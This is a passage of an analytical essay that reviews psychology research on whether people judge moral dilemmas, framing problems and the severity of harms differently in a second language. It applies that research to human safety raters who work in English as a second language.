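Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the disagreement. Stankovic and colleagues, who found the relationship in personal dilemmas, measured proficiency in the skill that the task required, reading or listening. The other two teams measured overall proficiency and had little statistical power. In the 91-experiment analysis, the estimated slope was −0.69, meaning that the effect got smaller as proficiency rose. If the slope is in log odds, as is usual, a rise of 40 percentage points on the proficiency scale would remove nearly all of the average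 effect. But the standard error was 0.88, larger than the slope, so the data are compatible with a much steeper decline or with none. The analysis therefore provides little evidence for or against the relationship that Stankovic and colleagues found.

Comparing averages across samples is a crude test of whether proficiency matters, because samples that differ in proficiency also differ in their languages and schooling. The evidence within single studies is mixed. Costa and colleagues found a smaller effect in their more proficient students, and Corey and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern on the footbridge dilemma when they combined their experiments. In Hu and colleagues' first study, the gap between people's proficiency in English and Spanish was unrelated to their choices. Nadarevic and colleagues used a vocabulary test rather than self-ratings alone, and found no reliable effect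 even though people scored clearly lower in English than in German.

Few experiments have tested people who use their L2 every day, as the rater in Manila does. The closest is probably Winskel and Bhatt's 2020 study of Hindi speakers with near-native English. According to Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues, it found no effect on the footbridge dilemma or on dilemmas set in a television game show, where the worst outcome was a fall into water and the loss of the prize money. Čavar and Tytus's study of proficient speakers immersed in their L2 also found no effect, but Nadarevic and colleagues point out that it had no control group. Its result could mean that immersion removes the effect, or that these speakers would have shown no effect even without immersion.

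Even fluent speakers may judge differently in their two languages, however. Miozzo and colleagues compared Italian with regional languages such as Venetian, which people learn in infancy and speak about as well as Italian. As Hu and colleagues describe it, people's emotional responses were equally strong in both, but they gave more utilitarian answers in the regional language. One of these experiments had 861 participants, the largest sample on Zhu and colleagues' list, and an effect of 0.37. Miozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to the settings in which people learn each language. If they are right, a fluent rater's judgments could still depend on the language, but it isn't obvious in which language she would be more utilitarian. Venetian is a language of the home, as Tagalog is for many people in Manila, while Italian and English are languages of school and work.

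Measuring language experience in more detail has so far produced more complicated results. Among the students Privitera and colleagues tested in English, the more proficient were less utilitarian in the personal organ dilemma, while those with longer immersion in English were more utilitarian in the personal version of the burning building dilemma. The researchers ran many analyses on only 46 people, so some of these patterns are probably chance. Del Maschio, Del Mauro and colleagues (2022), in *Foreign to whom?*, likewise found that people's language background mattered for some dilemmas but not others. In one dilemma, among people for whom English was not a dominant language, higher proficiency went with fewer utilitarian choices in late learners and more in early learners.

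The similarity of the two languages might also matter. Nadarevic and colleagues report that Circi and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 for dissimilar pairs such as English and Spanish, and only 0.06 for similar pairs such as English and German. This would explain the German null results, but not the Turkish one or the one from English speakers reading Spanish. Zhu and colleagues found almost the same effect within language families (0.23) as across them (0.21). The two analyses are partly compatible, because English and Spanish belong to the same broad family and so can count as similar in one and dissimilar in the other. Nadarevic and colleagues object that nobody has a good theory of why similarity should matter when proficiency doesn't. They also suspect that studies of similar languages happened to use more dilemmas per person.

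### Reading and listening

Susanne Brouwer reported in 2019 that Dutch speakers of English showed the effect when they heard dilemmas but not when they read them. Each experiment had 60 people and six dilemmas. Most rating tasks use written text, so if the effect depended on hearing the language, it would mainly affect raters who judge spoken conversations with a model.

The difference between listening and reading could easily be due to chance. Averaged over the six dilemmas, the effects that Zhu and colleagues list for these experiments are 0.43 for listening and 0.15 for reading. The difference of 0.28 has an estimated standard error of roughly 0.2. Wickelmaier's objection to the research on risk applies here too. The effects also varied widely between dilemmas. Among people who read the dilemmas, the effect was 1.52 for one impersonal dilemma and −0.87 for another.

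Listening is often harder than reading in a foreign language, so Brouwer's result could also reflect proficiency. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues place her listeners in the intermediate-proficiency group and her readers in the high-proficiency group, so the same comparison counts as evidence for both explanations. They also describe a later paper by Brouwer that found the effect when she combined written and spoken dilemmas, and Nadarevic and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Muda and others as evidence against a difference between listening and reading. In the 91-experiment analysis, format made no significant difference, but 82% of the experiments used written text, so there were few others to compare them with.

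### Premise 1 for moral dilemmas

Some people probably judge some moral dilemmas differently in a second language than in their first. The evidence is strongest for the footbridge dilemma, among people who learned the second language at school and read it moderately well. If 20% of them would push the man when asked in their first language, a reasonable guess is that 25 to 30% would in their second. The lower end seems more likely, given the missing studies and the recent null results. Yes-or-no answers to impersonal dilemmas probably change little, if at all.

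The foreign-language effect on moral judgment doesn't hold as a general rule about bilinguals. It varies so much between dilemmas and groups that researchers can't assume even its direction in a new setting. Meta-analysis can't separate the causes of this variation while proficiency, language pair and number of dilemmas all vary together, but many laboratories running the same dilemmas in the same format could. The trolley experiments give little reason to expect a shift of any particular size or direction in a rater who has worked in English as a second language for years, and the only way to find out is to test similar raters.

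## Risk, framing and perceived severity

The foreign-language effect got its name from experiments on risk, published two years before Costa and colleagues' experiments on the footbridge dilemma. Risk is also closer than that dilemma to what a safety rater judges. When the rater in Manila reads "you will regret it if this goes on", she may ask how likely the sender is to do something, how bad it would be, and whether an assistant should write the line anyway. Psychologists have studied all three judgments in a foreign language, though they haven't always distinguished between them.

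### The Asian disease problem

Much of this research uses a choice devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, known as the Asian disease problem. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and there are two programs to choose from. Some participants read about lives saved:

- Program A will save 200 people.
- Program B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one.

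The others read about deaths:

- With program A, 400 people will die.
- With program B, there is a one-in-three chance that no one will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will.

Program A saves 200 people for certain, and program B saves 200 on average. The two versions describe the same outcomes, yet most people choose the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. This is a framing effect, a change in choice when the same outcomes are described as gains or losses.

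Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), in *The Foreign-Language Effect*, gave three groups of students similar problems about 600,000 deaths or 600,000 lost jobs. They randomly assigned each student to a language and a version. In the first group, 77% of those who read about gains in their native English chose the sure option, compared with 47% of those who read about losses. The gap nearly vanished among those who read the problem in Japanese. The table gives the size of the framing effect as phi, a measure of association that is close here to the difference between the two shares (0.32 for the 30-point gap in English).

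| Native language | Foreign language | People | Framing effect in L1 | Framing effect in L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Japanese | 121 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Korean | English | 144 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| English | French | 103 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

Keysar and colleagues also tested the difference between L1 and L2 directly across all three groups, and it was clearly significant. They therefore avoided the mistake that Wickelmaier later found in the 2014 companion paper.

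Random answering would also make a framing effect disappear, so the researchers tested for it by giving the jobs problem in Spanish to 84 native English speakers. The sure option was chosen by 75% of the third who read about gains and 71% of the third who read about losses. The remaining third saw a much worse sure option, which saved only 1,000 jobs, while the gamble had a two-in-three chance of saving them all. Only 14% chose the sure option. Even if all of them were guessing, an equal share would have guessed the gamble, so only 28% of the students were answering at random. That much guessing would shrink a 30-point framing effect to about 22 points.

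A student who followed the numbers but missed whether they counted jobs saved or jobs lost would pass this check and also show no framing effect. But the researchers had students translate the material into their native language afterwards and excluded anyone who got a critical part wrong. A bigger weakness is that nobody in this last experiment read the problem in English, so it can't show that Spanish changed anything for these students.

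A smaller framing effect means that people choose more consistently, but it isn't evidence that the danger looks bigger or smaller to them. About three quarters of the students who read the ordinary versions in Spanish chose the safe option in both, so most of them were not being reckless.

Bets measure people's willingness to take risks more directly. Keysar and colleagues offered 146 Korean students, nearly all from the earlier experiment, imaginary coin-flip bets that were favourable on average. The students accepted 67% of the bets in English and 57% in Korean, and the difference came from the bets with larger stakes. In another experiment, 54 students in Chicago each received $15 in real money and could bet it one dollar at a time, either losing the dollar or winning $1.50. They bet 71% of the time in Spanish and 54% in English. The difference was 0.55 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*),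 but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.1.

### Larger samples and unknown odds

The framing result has not held up well. In a later online experiment, 475 people read the disease problem in English or Spanish. They included 207 native English speakers, 146 native Spanish speakers, and 122 people who had learned both languages from birth, so the design could separate the effect of reading in a foreign language from the effect of reading in English or Spanish in particular. The gap between the two framings reached almost 50 percentage points and was as large in the foreign language as in the native one. Only the people bilingual from birth who read Spanish showed a clearly smaller gap, about 25 points, and neither language was foreign to them.

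A preregistered follow-up with 503 native English speakers again found a framing effect of similar size in English and Spanish. Language did affect the same participants' answers to the footbridge dilemma, where about 41% would push the man in English and 50% in Spanish (an odds ratio of about 1.46, not far from the pooled 1.34). Carelessness, or a sample in which language could make no difference, is therefore unlikely to explain the framing result.

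Both experiments included a task more like rating, in which participants scored imaginary political candidates on a five-point scale. They first read a fact worded positively or negatively, much as a course can have a 90% success rate or a 10% failure rate. The positive wording raised the scores, and reading in L2 didn't reliably weaken this effect either.

Proficiency may explain part of the disagreement. The students whose framing effect disappeared in French rated their French at 3.8 out of 10, and the Koreans rated their English at 4.4. The 503 people in the follow-up had to pass a Spanish test, were 32 years old on average and took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They resemble working raters much more closely than the students do.

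Another proposed explanation is the amount of text. Korn, Heekeren and Oganian (2019), in *The framing effect in a monetary gambling task is robust*, had native German speakers choose between a gamble, drawn as a pie chart, and a sure amount described as money kept or money lost. Over all trials, 57% chose the sure amount when they could "keep" it and 38% when the rest was "lost". When the language stayed the same between trials, the gap was 18 points both in German and in English or French. A small laboratory experiment with real money also showed no effect of language. Korn and colleagues cite work by Winskel and others in which Thai speakers showed a smaller framing effect in English for two wordy problems, but not for a graphical gamble like this one.

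So a foreign language may change people's choices only when they read a fair amount of text in it. But this can't explain the results of the two English and Spanish experiments, whose participants read the disease problem in full. An earlier study by the same German team found a framing effect in both native and foreign languages, but the effect shrank when the instructions were in one language and the problem in the other. If that result is right, it could matter for raters who read English guidelines and then judge text in their own language.

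In all these problems people know the odds, which is rare outside the laboratory. Researchers in Italy asked 334 native Italian speakers, in Italian or English, whether they would stay with a source of reward that might decline or look for a better one. Language made no significant difference. It also had no significant effect on answers to two moral dilemmas, whether the text used "will" or "might" to describe the outcomes. By a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 1.8 or more for the choice about rewards, so a smaller effect is possible. Participants also reported more distress in English than in Italian, the opposite of what one would expect if a foreign language simply dulled emotion.

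### Likelihood, severity and acceptance

Decision theory separates how likely a harm is from how bad it would be, and multiplies the two to get the expected harm. If an illness rates 80 out of 100 for badness and a person has a 50% chance of getting it, the expected harm is 40. Whether to accept that risk also depends on what the person gets in return.

The everyday word "risk" can cover both likelihood and severity, and people tend to let one affect their judgment of the other. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports that weather forecasters in Southeast Asia let the severity of an impact affect their ratings of its likelihood. In Malaysia and the Philippines, changing the severity in the experiment had no direct effect on those ratings, perhaps because the survey wasn't in the forecasters' first language. That explanation is tentative, since the countries differ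 in many other ways. In every country, though, forecasters who thought an impact was more severe tended to rate it as more likely.

The best-known paper on judging hazards in a foreign language is *The Effect of Foreign Language in Judgments of Risk and Benefit* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Savadori, 2015). Native Italian speakers rated how risky and how beneficial 26 items, such as nuclear power plants, pesticides and travelling by airplane, were for Italian society. They answered in either Italian or English, on scales from 1 to 7, and were not given a definition of "risk". The first study had 92 students of English, and the second had 120 adults.

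| | Italian | English | Difference (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk, first study | 4.23 | 4.03 | 0.37 |
| Risk, second study | 4.22 | 3.96 | 0.47 |
| Benefit, first study | 3.71 | 3.97 | 0.42 |
| Benefit, second study | 3.97 | 4.16 | 0.33 |

In both studies, people judged hazards to be less risky and more beneficial in English. With people as the unit of analysis, the risk difference was significant only in the second study and the benefit difference only in the first. Together, the two studies provide reasonable evidence for both differences, with an average *d* of about 0.43 for risk (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.7) and 0.37 for benefit.

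These values of *d* make the shift look larger than it would be for a single rating, because each person's score is an average over 26 items, which removes most of the noise. The change is a fifth to a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, as if one rating in four or five had moved down by one point. That would seldom change the label of a clear case, but it could change the label of a case near a cut-off.

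### Illnesses and side effects

To find out which part of a risk judgment changes, researchers have to ask about the parts separately. Hayakawa, Pan and Marian (2021), in *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care*, did this with 160 native Mandarin speakers who lived in the United States and had studied at a university there. Each read ten scenarios in Mandarin or English. One explained that flu can cause fever and pneumonia, and that a flu shot would help but might cause soreness or an allergic reaction. Participants also read what percentage of people suffer such effects, either from the illness or from the treatment. They then answered on scales from 0 to 100:

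| Question | Mandarin | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How bad are these effects? | 71.8 | 60.5 |
| How likely are you to experience them? | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| How willing are you to have the treatment? | 65.4 | 65.0 |

The 11-point drop in severity is large. It is about 0.9 standard deviations for people's average ratings and perhaps 0.4 for single ratings, which vary much more. The drop was unrelated to how well people spoke English. Unlike most students in the research on moral dilemmas, these people used English in their daily lives, and they rated their English at 8 out of 10.

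Perceived likelihood hardly differed between the languages. People's estimates of their own risk followed the stated percentages slightly more closely in English, where going from 2% to 98% raised the estimate by about 5 points more than in Mandarin. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that the lower "risk" ratings for nuclear power and pesticides in the Italian studies may mostly have reflected lower perceived severity. They also point out that the studies differ in other ways, since the Italian participants were given no percentages and answered in words ("slightly risky") instead of numbers.

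People found illnesses less bad in English but were just as willing to prevent them, probably because the side effects seemed less bad as well. Suppose an illness rates 80 for severity with a likelihood of 50%, and the side effects rate 60 with a likelihood of 20%. The expected harms are 40 and 12, a difference of 28 in favour of treatment. Taking 11 points off both severity ratings reduces that difference only to about 25. In this experiment, each point of difference was associated with about 0.4 points of willingness, so the expected change is little more than one point out of 100, too small for a study of this size to detect. A rater who scores one message for harm usually has no second harm to weigh against it, so a shift in perceived severity could directly change the label.

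*Language changes medical judgments and beliefs* (Hayakawa, Pan and Marian, 2021), a companion paper, reports that people also found the illnesses easier to cure, less painful and less distressing in English. The average over five questions, one of which was only about how familiar the illness was, fell from 60.7 to 55.9. It is best to count the two papers as one sample, rather than treat the second as a replication, because they come from the same project and have groups of the same size and the same average ages.

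No native English speakers took part in Mandarin, so that sample can't separate the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of using English. The companion paper suggests that English itself may matter. In English, the participants agreed more with challenging a doctor's opinion and with accepting experimental treatment. Hayakawa and colleagues connect this to individualistic norms that come with the language. English might also bring different norms about pain, or the Mandarin word for "bad" might be milder, so that people choose higher numbers for the same illness. The Italian studies have the same limitation. In the experiment with 475 people, candidates received slightly higher scores overall in Spanish than in English (*d* = 0.18), though this difference didn't recur in the follow-up.

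If reading in a foreign language lowers severity ratings, the rater in Manila will score the same English text lower than an equally strict native speaker of English. But if English itself lowers them, the native speaker's scores will be lower too, and comparing the two raters will not show the effect.

### Premise 1 for risk

The studies measured different parts of a risk judgment, and the results depend on which part it was:

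| What people judged | Measured by | Change in L2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | Hayakawa and colleagues | No overall change |
| Severity | Hayakawa and colleagues, and the companion paper | Lower |
| "Risk", which mixes the two | Hadjichristidis and colleagues | Slightly lower |
| Acceptance of bets | Keysar and colleagues | More bets accepted |
| Acceptance of treatment | Hayakawa and colleagues | No overall change |
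| Choice between a sure option and a gamble, by frame | Keysar and colleagues, Korn and colleagues, and the experiments with 475 and 503 people | Framing effect gone in small student groups, unchanged in larger samples |

There is little sign that using a foreign language generally shifts judgments of likelihood. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, asked 496 students in Barcelona to rank statements about people by probability. Many made the classic error of ranking "works in a bank and is a feminist activist" above "works in a bank", and they made it about as often in English as in Spanish. However, *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes a study in which German speakers were less optimistic in a foreign language. Less optimistic people think bad events more likely, so this effect would make the world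 seem more dangerous in L2.

Acceptance is hard to predict. The same chapter describes Chinese speakers who gambled more cautiously in English after good news, but Hayakawa and colleagues describe another study in which good news in English made Chinese speakers gamble more. In Hong Kong, people were readier to get a COVID-19 vaccine after reading about it in English, apparently because they trusted the English information more. That trust depends on what local people associate with the language, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same in Manila or Nairobi.

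Premise 1 is most plausible for severity, which is also the part of a risk judgment closest to a harm score. Harms fairly consistently seem milder in L2, and the evidence includes people who use their second language every day. However, that evidence comes from one sample of 160 people and two Italian studies that measured severity only indirectly, and the foreign language was always English. A crossed experiment, with native English speakers rating the same harms in Mandarin or Italian, would be a much better test. The original claim about framing is weaker. A foreign language may remove the framing effect for some students with modest proficiency, but there is no good reason to expect this in experienced raters.

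## What changes in the judge

If the rater in Manila judges a threat more mildly in English than in Tagalog, she must be reading or weighing it differently. Premise 2 is that the difference reflects a change in judgment, not only misunderstanding or guessing. There is so little direct evidence on people who use their second language every day that the best way to predict how the effect would apply to them is to find out what causes it.

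### Four explanations

Costa and colleagues favoured weaker emotion as the explanation for the effect. In the theory they drew on, a quick emotional reaction supports the rule against killing, while slower reasoning about consequences supports saving more people. A language learned in a classroom evokes less emotion, so people using one should be less inclined to follow the rule.

A rival explanation, based on the same theory, is that people deliberate more in a foreign language. Reading it is harder, which might make them slow down and think more carefully about the outcome.

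Geipel and colleagues proposed that people have poorer access to norms when using a second language. Children learn many social and moral rules in their native language, mostly as prohibitions of particular acts, and people recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. A rule against pushing people may therefore come to mind less readily in a second language.

The remaining explanation is mental load. Understanding the text uses attention, which leaves less for everything else, including comparing one death with five.

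These explanations differ in what they predict about a person's concern for rules and for outcomes:

| Explanation | Concern for rules in L2 | Concern for outcomes in L2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker emotion | Lower | Unchanged, or lower if people also feel less for the five |
| More deliberation | Unchanged | Higher |
| Poorer access to norms | Lower | Unchanged |
| Greater mental load | Mostly unchanged | Lower |

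Weaker emotion, more deliberation and poorer access to norms would each make people more willing to push the man, so the footbridge dilemma alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Distress and the lost wallet

Geipel and colleagues tested the emotional explanation, which earlier studies had proposed without measuring emotions. They first checked that the effect occurred. Among 105 Italian students, 13% would push the man when they read the footbridge dilemma in Italian, compared with 36% in German and 43% in English. The students also answered a question with no moral content, about whether to take a train or a bus to a meeting. In Italian, 87% gave the expected answer, compared with 92% in the foreign languages, so there is no sign that many were guessing.

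The second study, which added measures of emotion, had 152 Chinese students judge both trolley dilemmas in Chinese or English. They also rated how permissible each act was, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), and how upset, worried and sad the dilemma had made them.

| | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would push the man | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Would divert the trolley | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Permissibility of pushing (1 to 7) | 1.44 | 2.84 |
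| Distress, both dilemmas together (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 4.88 |

English lowered the students' distress, as the emotional explanation requires, but it did so about equally in both dilemmas, and only the footbridge answers changed. The students also found the switch dilemma slightly more upsetting than the footbridge dilemma (5.30 against 4.96), although they were much more willing to act in it.

Geipel and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. English raised the permissibility rating for pushing by 1.41 points. The rise was still 1.40 points after adjusting for distress, though it should have shrunk if lower distress were the reason. The paper labels the 1.40 figure the indirect effect, but it must be the direct one. The confidence interval for the part that passed through distress ran from −0.09 to 0.11, so distress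 as they measured it explains at most about 8% of the effect.

That is strong evidence against distress as measured, but weaker evidence against emotion in general. The students rated their feelings after they had decided, and sadness about a terrible situation isn't the same as recoiling from pushing someone. The rating scale may also have hidden part of the change. *Foreign Language Effect in Decision-making*, by Miozzo, Navarrete and colleagues, describes experiments in which people reported stronger emotions when the scale's labels were in a foreign language, apparently because words for strong feelings seem weaker in that language and people choose a higher number to compensate. If so, distress in English fell by more than half a point. English labels on a severity scale might similarly raise raters' scores and offset some of the mildness they perceive, but the experiments found this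 effect only for ratings of emotion.

Other studies found that emotion does play a role. In the Italian study of hazards such as nuclear power, people's feelings about the hazards accounted for the lower risk ratings in English. Kirova and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which emotion also mediated the effect on highly emotional moral dilemmas. Participants used more emotionally charged words to justify their decisions in their first language.

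Geipel and colleagues' third study asked what kind of dilemma shows the effect. About 70 native German speakers rated the two trolley cases and two new scenarios in German or English, again from 1 to 7:

| Act | German | English | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push the man off the footbridge | 1.53 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| Keep the cash from a rich stranger's lost wallet | 1.90 | 2.42 | 0.52 |
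| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding | 2.18 | 2.63 | 0.45 |
| Divert the trolley | 3.67 | 3.87 | 0.20 |

Only the differences for the footbridge and the wallet were significant. The norm explanation comes from this pattern, since there are familiar rules against pushing people and keeping lost wallets, but none against flipping switches. The crying baby dilemma doesn't fit this explanation, because few rules are stronger than the one against killing a child. Geipel and colleagues suggest that people made an exception because the soldiers would have killed the baby anyway.

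The data give little reason to make that exception. The difference for the baby is almost as large as the one for the wallet, and the language effect did not vary detectably across the four scenarios (p = .81). A general leniency of a third to half a point would explain the results about as well.

The wallet case is still the most informative of the four. Keeping the money benefits only the finder, so people who found it more acceptable in English were not showing more concern for the greater good. If the shifts in judgment on the footbridge and wallet cases have the same cause, "more utilitarian" is a poor description of how a foreign language changes people's judgments.

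Bodily reactions suggest how emotion, norms and load might work together. In their paper on medical judgments, Hayakawa and colleagues describe an experiment by Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn, who measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people read ethical and selfish statements. In a foreign language, people agreed more with the selfish statements and were more aroused overall, but their arousal differed less between the two kinds of statement. The strain of using the language may have masked the reaction that normally helps people notice that something is wrong. On this account, people's feelings are no weaker in L2 but are a poorer guide to the case they are judging.

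### More thought or less capacity

The least supported explanation of the foreign-language effect is that using a foreign language makes people deliberate more. In *Using a foreign language does not make you think more*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues pooled data from earlier experiments in which 1,515 people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an obvious but wrong answer, or a numeracy test. People using a foreign language did not resist the obvious answers more often, as they should have if it made them more reflective. They also did not calculate better, as they should have if it made them put in more effort.

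Results from smaller samples can easily differ. In 2017 Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues gave a longer reflection test in two of the experiments in *Thinking more or feeling less*. German speakers did slightly better in English than in German (1.97 correct answers against 1.61). English speakers did clearly worse in Spanish than in English (2.25 against 3.08). So when Costa and colleagues found that more students solved at least one of these problems in L2, the cause was probably a difference between their classes, or chance. In both of the 2017 experiments, people also reported liking effortful thinking less when they answered in L2.

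Logic puzzles may not show how long someone thinks about a moral question. Hu and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas in Spanish, but their answers were no more utilitarian, so they probably spent the extra time reading.

That fits the load explanation. *Effects of collaboration on the foreign language side effect* (Hirami, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people do a task that needs thought, such as mental arithmetic, while they process sentences. The arithmetic suffers more when the sentences are in a foreign language, even though it involves no foreign words. Among Chinese students in Japan who had all passed the highest level of the standard Japanese test, those with better Japanese showed less of this interference, while the length of their stay made no difference. Years of exposure to English may therefore reduce a rater's mental load only to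 the extent that they have improved her English.

On its own, though, load can't explain the footbridge result, because it tends to make people less utilitarian.

### When both languages are native

The experiments by Miozzo and colleagues with regional languages of Italy offer a way to separate emotion from access to norms, because people who grew up speaking both Italian and a regional language should feel the full emotional weight of each.

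The researchers checked this with 217 fluent speakers of Venetian, who heard endearments, insults and parental reprimands and rated how strongly each affected them. The ratings were nearly the same in both languages. In a second task, another 230 speakers rated the emotions that pictures evoked, and their ratings differed just as little between the languages.

Choices did differ. The table gives results from three further groups:

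| | Italian | Regional language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would push the man (Venetian, 225 people) | 25% | 39% |
| Would push the man (Bergamasque, 861 people) | 15% | 30% |
| Framing effect in the disease problem (Venetian, 195 people) | 33 points | 3 points |

The footbridge results correspond to odds ratios of about 1.9 and 2.4, well above the 1.34 that the largest meta-analysis found for foreign languages. Neither weaker emotion nor difficulty with the language can easily explain them, because these participants were fluent and heard the text instead of reading it.

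Miozzo and colleagues explain their result with a version of access to norms. People encounter public morality in school, in print and in church, and in Italy all of that happens in Italian, so a moral question asked in Venetian brings fewer of those rules to mind. This differs slightly from Geipel and colleagues' explanation, which emphasised childhood. Parents who speak Venetian at home presumably also scold in it, so if childhood prohibitions explained the effect, Venetian should have made people at least as strict as Italian did.

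The evidence has gaps. The people who rated the phrases were not the ones who judged the dilemma. Nobody measured how the footbridge dilemma itself made people feel, and nobody measured emotion in Bergamasque at all. Different speakers recorded the Italian and regional versions of the dilemma, so some of the difference could come from the voices. People may also have taken the question less seriously because formal questions are unusual in a language spoken mostly at home and in bars. Even so, two fairly large groups gave the same result, which the emotional explanation would not have predicted.

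### Separating rules from outcomes

To find out what "more utilitarian" means, researchers need dilemmas in which a rule and a good outcome don't always conflict. Process dissociation, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted to moral judgment, uses pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a police officer considers torturing a prisoner to find hidden bombs. In the first version the bombs will injure people, so torture may do more good than harm. In the second they will only spray cafés with paint, so it won't. Someone who cares about rules should reject torture in both versions, while someone who cares only about outcomes should reject it only in the second.

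The method treats each answer as the result of up to two steps. With probability *U*, the person decides by the outcome. If not, then with probability *D* she follows the rule and rejects the harm, and otherwise she accepts it. The share who reject the harm is then:

- when it doesn't pay, *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*
- when it pays, (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second share from the first leaves *U*. Dividing the second share by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

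Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, provide figures to try this on. Over all their participants and languages, people accepted about 49% of harms that paid and 16% of those that didn't, so they rejected 51% and 84%. That gives

*U* = 0.84 − 0.51 = 0.33

*D* = 0.51 / (1 − 0.33) = 0.76.

(Researchers calculate the scores for each person and then average them, which gives slightly different numbers.)

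In all these dilemmas, following the rule means doing nothing, so a high *D* remains ambiguous. Someone who dislikes intervening in anything will reject the torture every time and get a high *D*, whatever she thinks of the rule.

The CNI (consequences, norms and inaction) model adds dilemmas in which the rule requires action. *Beyond Trolleyology* illustrates the model with the director of a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a drug would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student, so a rule forbids giving it. In the other two, sending the student home for treatment might spread the virus, but she will die otherwise, so a rule requires the director to send her. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to old people and children in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which changes whether acting does more good than harm.

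In the model, the person follows the consequences with probability *C*. If not, she follows the norm with probability *N*. If she follows neither, she does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. The last column below continues the calculation. Its first two figures are the acceptance rates from Peressotti and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

| The rule | Does acting pay? | Share who act | Example |
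| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbids the act | Yes | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 49% |
| Forbids the act | No | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 16% |
| Requires the act | Yes | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 73% |
| Requires the act | No | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 40% |

The first two rows differ only by *C*, so *C* = 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33. The second and fourth rows differ only by (1 − *C*)*N*, so

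*N* = (0.40 − 0.16) / 0.67 = 0.36.

The second row then gives

*I* = 1 − 0.16 / (0.67 × 0.64) = 0.63.

An *I* above 0.5 means a general preference for doing nothing. Using only the first two rows, process dissociation put concern for rules at 0.76. In this example, 0.36 of that is concern for the rule and the other 0.40 is reluctance to act.

Real data don't fit four equations with three unknowns perfectly, so researchers find the values that come closest and check how large the remaining error is. The scores for consequences and norms are fairly stable when the same people are tested again a month later (correlations of .81 and .84), but the score for inaction is much less stable (.41).

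### Less of both

Hayakawa and colleagues used process dissociation in six 2017 experiments with about 1,280 people who spoke German, English or Spanish. Concern for rules (*D*) was lower in the foreign language in all six, by 0.24 standard deviations on average. Concern for outcomes (*U*) fell by 0.25 on average, but reliably in only three. If the foreign language made people deliberate more, *U* should have risen, but it did not rise reliably in any experiment.

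In *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies* (2018), Muda, Niszczota and colleagues found declines in both tendencies. They conclude that people using a foreign language feel less concern for every potential victim, both the one who would be harmed and the many who would be saved. Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski (2019) found a similar result with the CNI model, as people became less sensitive to both norms and consequences. Kirova and colleagues found lower concern for rules and no rise in concern for outcomes. Nadarevic and colleagues' German experiments are the exception, with no reliable effect on any of the three CNI scores.

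People can give more utilitarian answers while caring less about outcomes. The share who accept a harm when its benefits outweigh it is 1 − (1 − *U*) × *D*. With the scores from the worked example, *U* = 0.33 and *D* = 0.76, this is 49%. If both scores fell in L2, to 0.28 and 0.60, the share would rise to 57%, because the rule against harm would lose more influence than the outcome would. Someone who saw only these dilemmas would report a utilitarian shift. But when the harm outweighs the benefits, and a utilitarian would reject it, the share who accept it would also rise, from 16% to 29%.

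If *D* fell only to 0.70, the two declines would almost cancel out, and the share who accept harm that leads to the better outcome would be 50%, practically unchanged. This may be why neither Hayakawa and colleagues nor Peressotti and colleagues found a language effect on the standard dilemmas in which harm leads to the better outcome. It could also explain some of the null results in other studies.

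Peressotti and colleagues tested 310 Italians in Italian or English and 298 in Italian or Venetian. Concern for rules fell from 0.74 in Italian to 0.69 in English, and from 0.77 in Italian to 0.70 in Venetian, while concern for outcomes did not change significantly. These averages imply that people were barely more willing to accept harm when it led to a better overall outcome (53% in Italian and 54% in English, for example). When it didn't, the implied acceptance rose from about 17% to 21% in English and from 15% to 20% in Venetian. This second shift is more worrying for safety ratings, since much of the text that raters see describes harm with no offsetting benefit.

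But random answering could also explain the lower scores on both measures, because random answers don't depend on rules or outcomes. If 12% of the answers in English had been coin flips, acceptance would have risen from 17% to 21% for harm that isn't outweighed by its benefits and stayed at 53% for harm that is, nearly identical to the result above. The nearly equal declines in Hayakawa and colleagues' experiments are also consistent with random answering.

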